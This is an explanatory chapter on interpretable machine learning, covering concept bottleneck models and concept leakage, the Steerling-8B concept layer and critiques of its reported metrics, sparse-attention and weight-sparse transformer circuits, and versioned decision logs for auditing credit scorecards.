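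When inputs are correlated, as salary and deposits are, two scorecards can make the same decisions but give a refused applicant different reasons, even though the feature, model and decision explanations agree perfectly within each scorecard. So developers still need the retraining check, even for a model that anyone can read. As the jam model showed, agreement between the levels is also no evidence that the model's terms are facts about the world.

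### Concept bottlenecks

Curves work for incomes and ages but not for pixels, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first translates the input into named concepts and then predicts from those:

c = φ(x)

y = ψ(c)

Here φ is usually a neural network, c is a list of concept strengths, and ψ turns those strengths into a prediction. When ψ is a weighted sum, it is a scorecard whose features are concepts. Training needs examples in which people have labelled both the concepts and the outcome, and it penalises errors in predicting either.

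Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model estimates a patient's risk from a chest X-ray as

risk = 0.1 + 0.5 × fluid + 0.3 × enlarged heart

and that it finds fluid at 0.9 and an enlarged heart at 0.2. The risk is 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.06, or 0.61. A radiologist who sees that the "fluid" is the shadow of a tube can set that concept to 0, and the risk falls to 0.16. The correction needs no retraining, and the explanation changes with the prediction.

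This design is vulnerable to what researchers call leakage, where a concept's strength includes information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose the hospital uses one scanner for emergencies and another for routine visits. For equally healthy lungs, the model might put fluid at 0.3 on images from the emergency scanner and at 0.2 on the rest. The 0.1 difference adds 0.05 to the predicted risk of every emergency patient. The contributions still add up exactly to the predicted risk, but part of the contribution labelled "fluid" reflects which scanner was used.

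Leakage makes it harder to guarantee that a prediction ignores a concept such as race or gender, which is one of the main attractions of these models. Sankaran suggests that editing the bottleneck can ensure this, but setting "gender" to 0 removes only that term. The strengths of other concepts can still carry information about gender. An auditor can check for this by taking people with the same true concept labels and testing whether another program can guess their gender from the strengths.

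One defence is to train ψ on the labels that people supplied instead of the strengths that φ predicts. ψ then never learns to exploit hidden information, although an accidental difference such as the scanner's 0.1 still reaches the output. Rounding all strengths to 0 or 1 would remove small differences like this one, but it would also hide how certain the model was, and the rounding errors could depend on the scanner.

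### Steerling-8B

No short list of concepts can cover everything a language model needs to write about. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, therefore combines 33,732 named concepts with about three times as many unnamed ones. The results below come from the company's own paper on how it built the model, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

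At each position in the text, an otherwise ordinary transformer produces a list of activations, h. The concept layer splits this list into three parts:

h = (k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …) + (u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …) + ε

Each k is the strength of a named concept, and each K is that concept's fixed direction. The u and U terms do the same for unnamed concepts, and ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score of a possible next token y splits in the same way:

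score of y = Σ kᵢ (Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ (Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

W_y is the output layer's direction for that token. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at any position, so the list of terms is long but limited.

The product Kᵢ · W_y doesn't depend on the text. These products form a table with about 135,000 rows for concepts and 100,281 columns for tokens. Each row shows which tokens a concept promotes, and multiplying the row by the concept's strength in one text gives that concept's contribution to one output. If "football" has a strength of 0.9 and a product of 4 with the token "goal", it adds 3.6 to that token's score. As with log-odds, the contributions add up on the scale of scores. A concept that raises every token's score by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

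This scorecard covers only the model's last step. The transformer that computes the strengths is as opaque as any other, so an auditor can see how "football" affects the next token but not what makes the model detect football. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The terms add up to the token's score | Algebra, for every text |
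| Changing a strength in the concept layer, with all else fixed, changes the score by a known amount | Algebra, for every text |
| The names describe what the concepts do | A language model's ratings, averaging 3.8 out of 5 |
| Concepts account for most of the score | A metric of about 0.88 that also counts unnamed concepts |
| Named and unnamed concepts carry different information | A measure of linear overlap, which rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction training |

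The first claim is weak because ε is defined as the difference between h and the two sums, so the terms would add up even if all the concept directions were random. The value of the explanation therefore depends on the last three rows.

The names come from an automated process. A language model wrote free-form tags for 44 million short passages, and a program grouped about 14 million different tags into clusters. The language model then named the clusters and merged those that overlapped. To test the result, Madsen and colleagues sampled 100 concepts and showed people the words most typical of each concept's passages. People reported a recognizable idea in 55 per cent of their responses and incoherence in 17 per cent. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, they rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50.

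This study is decent evidence that the names fit the passages, but it doesn't show that the trained model uses each direction for the concept it is named after. The 3.8 in the table is more direct evidence of that, because the judge compared each name with the tokens that the concept promotes. But a concept can promote the right tokens and also respond to other things.

The reported error in detecting concepts, rounded to 0.002, doesn't show that the detector does better than one that ignores the text. The error is an average over all 33,732 named concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. In a test sample, the program that labelled the training data found about eight concepts per passage. At that rate, a detector that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text would also have an error of about 0.002. The actual detector may be much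 better than this.

The share of the score that comes from concepts can mislead too. The metric adds the absolute values of the named and unnamed totals, then divides by that sum plus the absolute value of the leftover. If named concepts add 5 to a score, unnamed ones subtract 5 and the leftover adds 1, the metric is 10/11, or 91 per cent, even though the concepts cancel out and the final score of 1 equals the leftover. The metric would be just as high if named concepts contributed nothing and unnamed ones contributed 10. An organisation that relies on these explanations should ask for the named, unnamed and leftover terms separately for each output.

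Madsen and colleagues took steps against leakage. Early in training, they fed the output layer the correct labels for named concepts instead of the model's own estimates. They later phased this out because correct labels aren't available when the model is in use. After that, training to predict text could lead the model to encode extra information in the strengths, which they acknowledge can happen in such a design. A separate penalty discourages overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but it measures only linear overlap and can't detect when a named concept carries information that its name doesn't describe.

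At first, the developers could read some concepts in the model that they could not control. After the main training run, they tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its activations in earlier layers. About a third of the less frequent concepts never switched on, however large the addition. The exact equation did not help, because it describes changes in the concept layer, not how earlier layers respond to an added direction. The developers then trained the model to respond to such additions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the score for the presence of the requested concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06.

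The same report also scores each input token using Integrated Gradients, with a mask token as the baseline. This baseline is more natural than a row of zeros because masks appeared throughout the model's training. But the method also runs the model on blends of masks and real tokens, which did not appear in training. The scores are still complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem's limits on what users can infer from such scores remain relevant.

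The base Steerling-8B model averages 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, about 10 per cent below the mean of six open models of similar size whose developers used 2 to 16 times more computing power. It beats two of the six, LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B, but is almost 16 points behind the best, OLMo 2. The gap is wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averages 33.6 per cent on a different set of six benchmarks, about a quarter below the mean of the five models compared. All these competitors are well behind today's strongest models.

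These comparisons can't isolate the effect of readable concepts on performance, because the models also differ in computing power, data and design. For a cleaner test, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer. They conclude that the layer carries a small performance penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The direct comparisons support a modest penalty at the sizes tested, but it is less certain that this holds for larger models. In a network with 10 million parameters, the concept layer made up about 89 per cent of the whole model, compared with 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. This put the smallest models at an unusual disadvantage, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it otherwise would.

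Without the leftover term, the concepts would account for the entire score. The developers tried removing the term but kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it. This is direct evidence that some of what the model needs still lies outside its concepts, both named and unnamed.

### Networks with fewer connections

In Steerling-8B, the parts of the computation have names, but the computation is no simpler. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They start with language models that others have trained and remove most of the connections between the parts, without naming the parts.

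Ordinary attention gives every earlier token at least a tiny weight, so information can flow between all of them. Draye and colleagues add a gate between each pair of tokens. The gate from token j to token i opens with probability

p = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where q and k are the lists of numbers that attention already uses to compare tokens, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A closed gate sets the weight to exactly zero. Further training then minimises

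(expected number of open gates) + λ × (prediction loss − τ)

where τ is the highest loss the developer will accept. The program lowers λ while the loss is below τ, which puts more pressure on the gates, and raises λ when the loss exceeds τ. In this way, training keeps removing connections until the model's predictions begin to suffer.

The small model GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B, with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44 per cent. Draye and colleagues set the permitted loss slightly above the original, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo-7B, although they describe performance as unchanged. The models could therefore be about 2 and 4 per cent more uncertain about the next token, which is a small increase for removing over 99 per cent of the connections. However, the training texts were short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for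 OLMo-7B, so performance might suffer more on tasks that depend on a distant part of a long document.

To see whether the models became easier to explain, Draye and colleagues looked for the circuits behind simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated string of letters. They ranked the components by how much replacing each one changed the answer, then added components from the top of the ranking until these accounted for 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. The circuits in the sparse models had up to 4 times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections.

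Rankings from a single sentence gave largely the same results as rankings averaged over many versions of a task. This is encouraging for generalising from one output, because circuits in ordinary small models had varied considerably between prompts. Sparse attention also helps with attribution graphs, which don't show why the model attended to one token and not another. When only a few heads connect two features, a researcher can examine each of them. But the MLP blocks remain dense, and a circuit that explains 90 per cent of a preference on sample prompts is not a proof.

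Researchers at OpenAI trained small language models from scratch while holding most of the weights at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). At the same prediction loss, the circuits for individual tasks were about 16 times smaller on average than in ordinary models. One circuit, small enough for a person to follow from input to output, closes a quotation with the matching mark. One channel detects that a quotation has begun, another records whether the mark is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the quotation.

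These models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, so the method is impractical for large systems at present. Sparse attention needs far less computing power but simplifies only one part of the network. In both cases, the circuits explain the sparse model, so a company that studies a sparse version and deploys the original still has to show that the two work in the same way.

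### Keeping the explanations linked

An organisation can connect the levels in its records even if it can't replace its model. It needs a feature dictionary, a description of the model, and a log of decisions with their explanations. All three should carry the same version number, so that anyone reading a logged decision can find the feature definitions and the model behind it.

For the invented scorecard, a log entry would contain the applicant's income, debt and history, the points 20, 15 and 0, the total of 35, the cut-off of 50 and the refusal. The lender could then run four routine tests:

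1. Enter the logged values into the logged version of the model, and check that it makes the same decision.
2. Add up the points, and check that they match the total.
3. Collect all entries in the same income band, and check that they have the same income points.
4. Go back to a sample of payslips, and work out the incomes again from the definition in the dictionary.

The third test rebuilds part of the model from its decisions. If two people in the same band have different income points, either the lender used two versions of the model or the model contains an interaction that the description omits. The fourth test catches changes in what a feature means, which the other tests can't. If the lender starts recording household income instead of personal income without updating the dictionary, all the sums still work, but the word "income" in a refusal notice now means something else. The lender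 can use the formula behind the earlier samples of 299 to calculate how many payslips to check.

Models that need separate explanations require longer entries. A SHAP score depends on the baseline applicants and the random draws, so the lender has to store both to reproduce it exactly. If the lender recomputes the score with new draws, it needs to investigate only a difference too large for sampling error to explain. Labels for internal features apply to one trained autoencoder or transcoder, and the developer should not reuse them for the next. Even in Steerling-8B, where the list of names stays fixed, retraining can change what each direction does.

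A model-level claim should also include a date. If a lender reports that two applicants with the same income usually get the same decision, it should recalculate how often this happens from each new batch of decisions. The rate can change because someone altered the model or because different people started to apply, and the model's version numbers help to tell which.

These tests find mismatches between records but miss mistakes that all the records share. The pneumonia model would have passed them all with its asthma term in place, so someone with medical knowledge still has to read the curves. Linked records are most useful in a dispute. Dun & Bradstreet showed CK a favourable score that did not match the profile behind her refusal. With a versioned log, a court's expert could rerun the original assessment and find where the two accounts differ.
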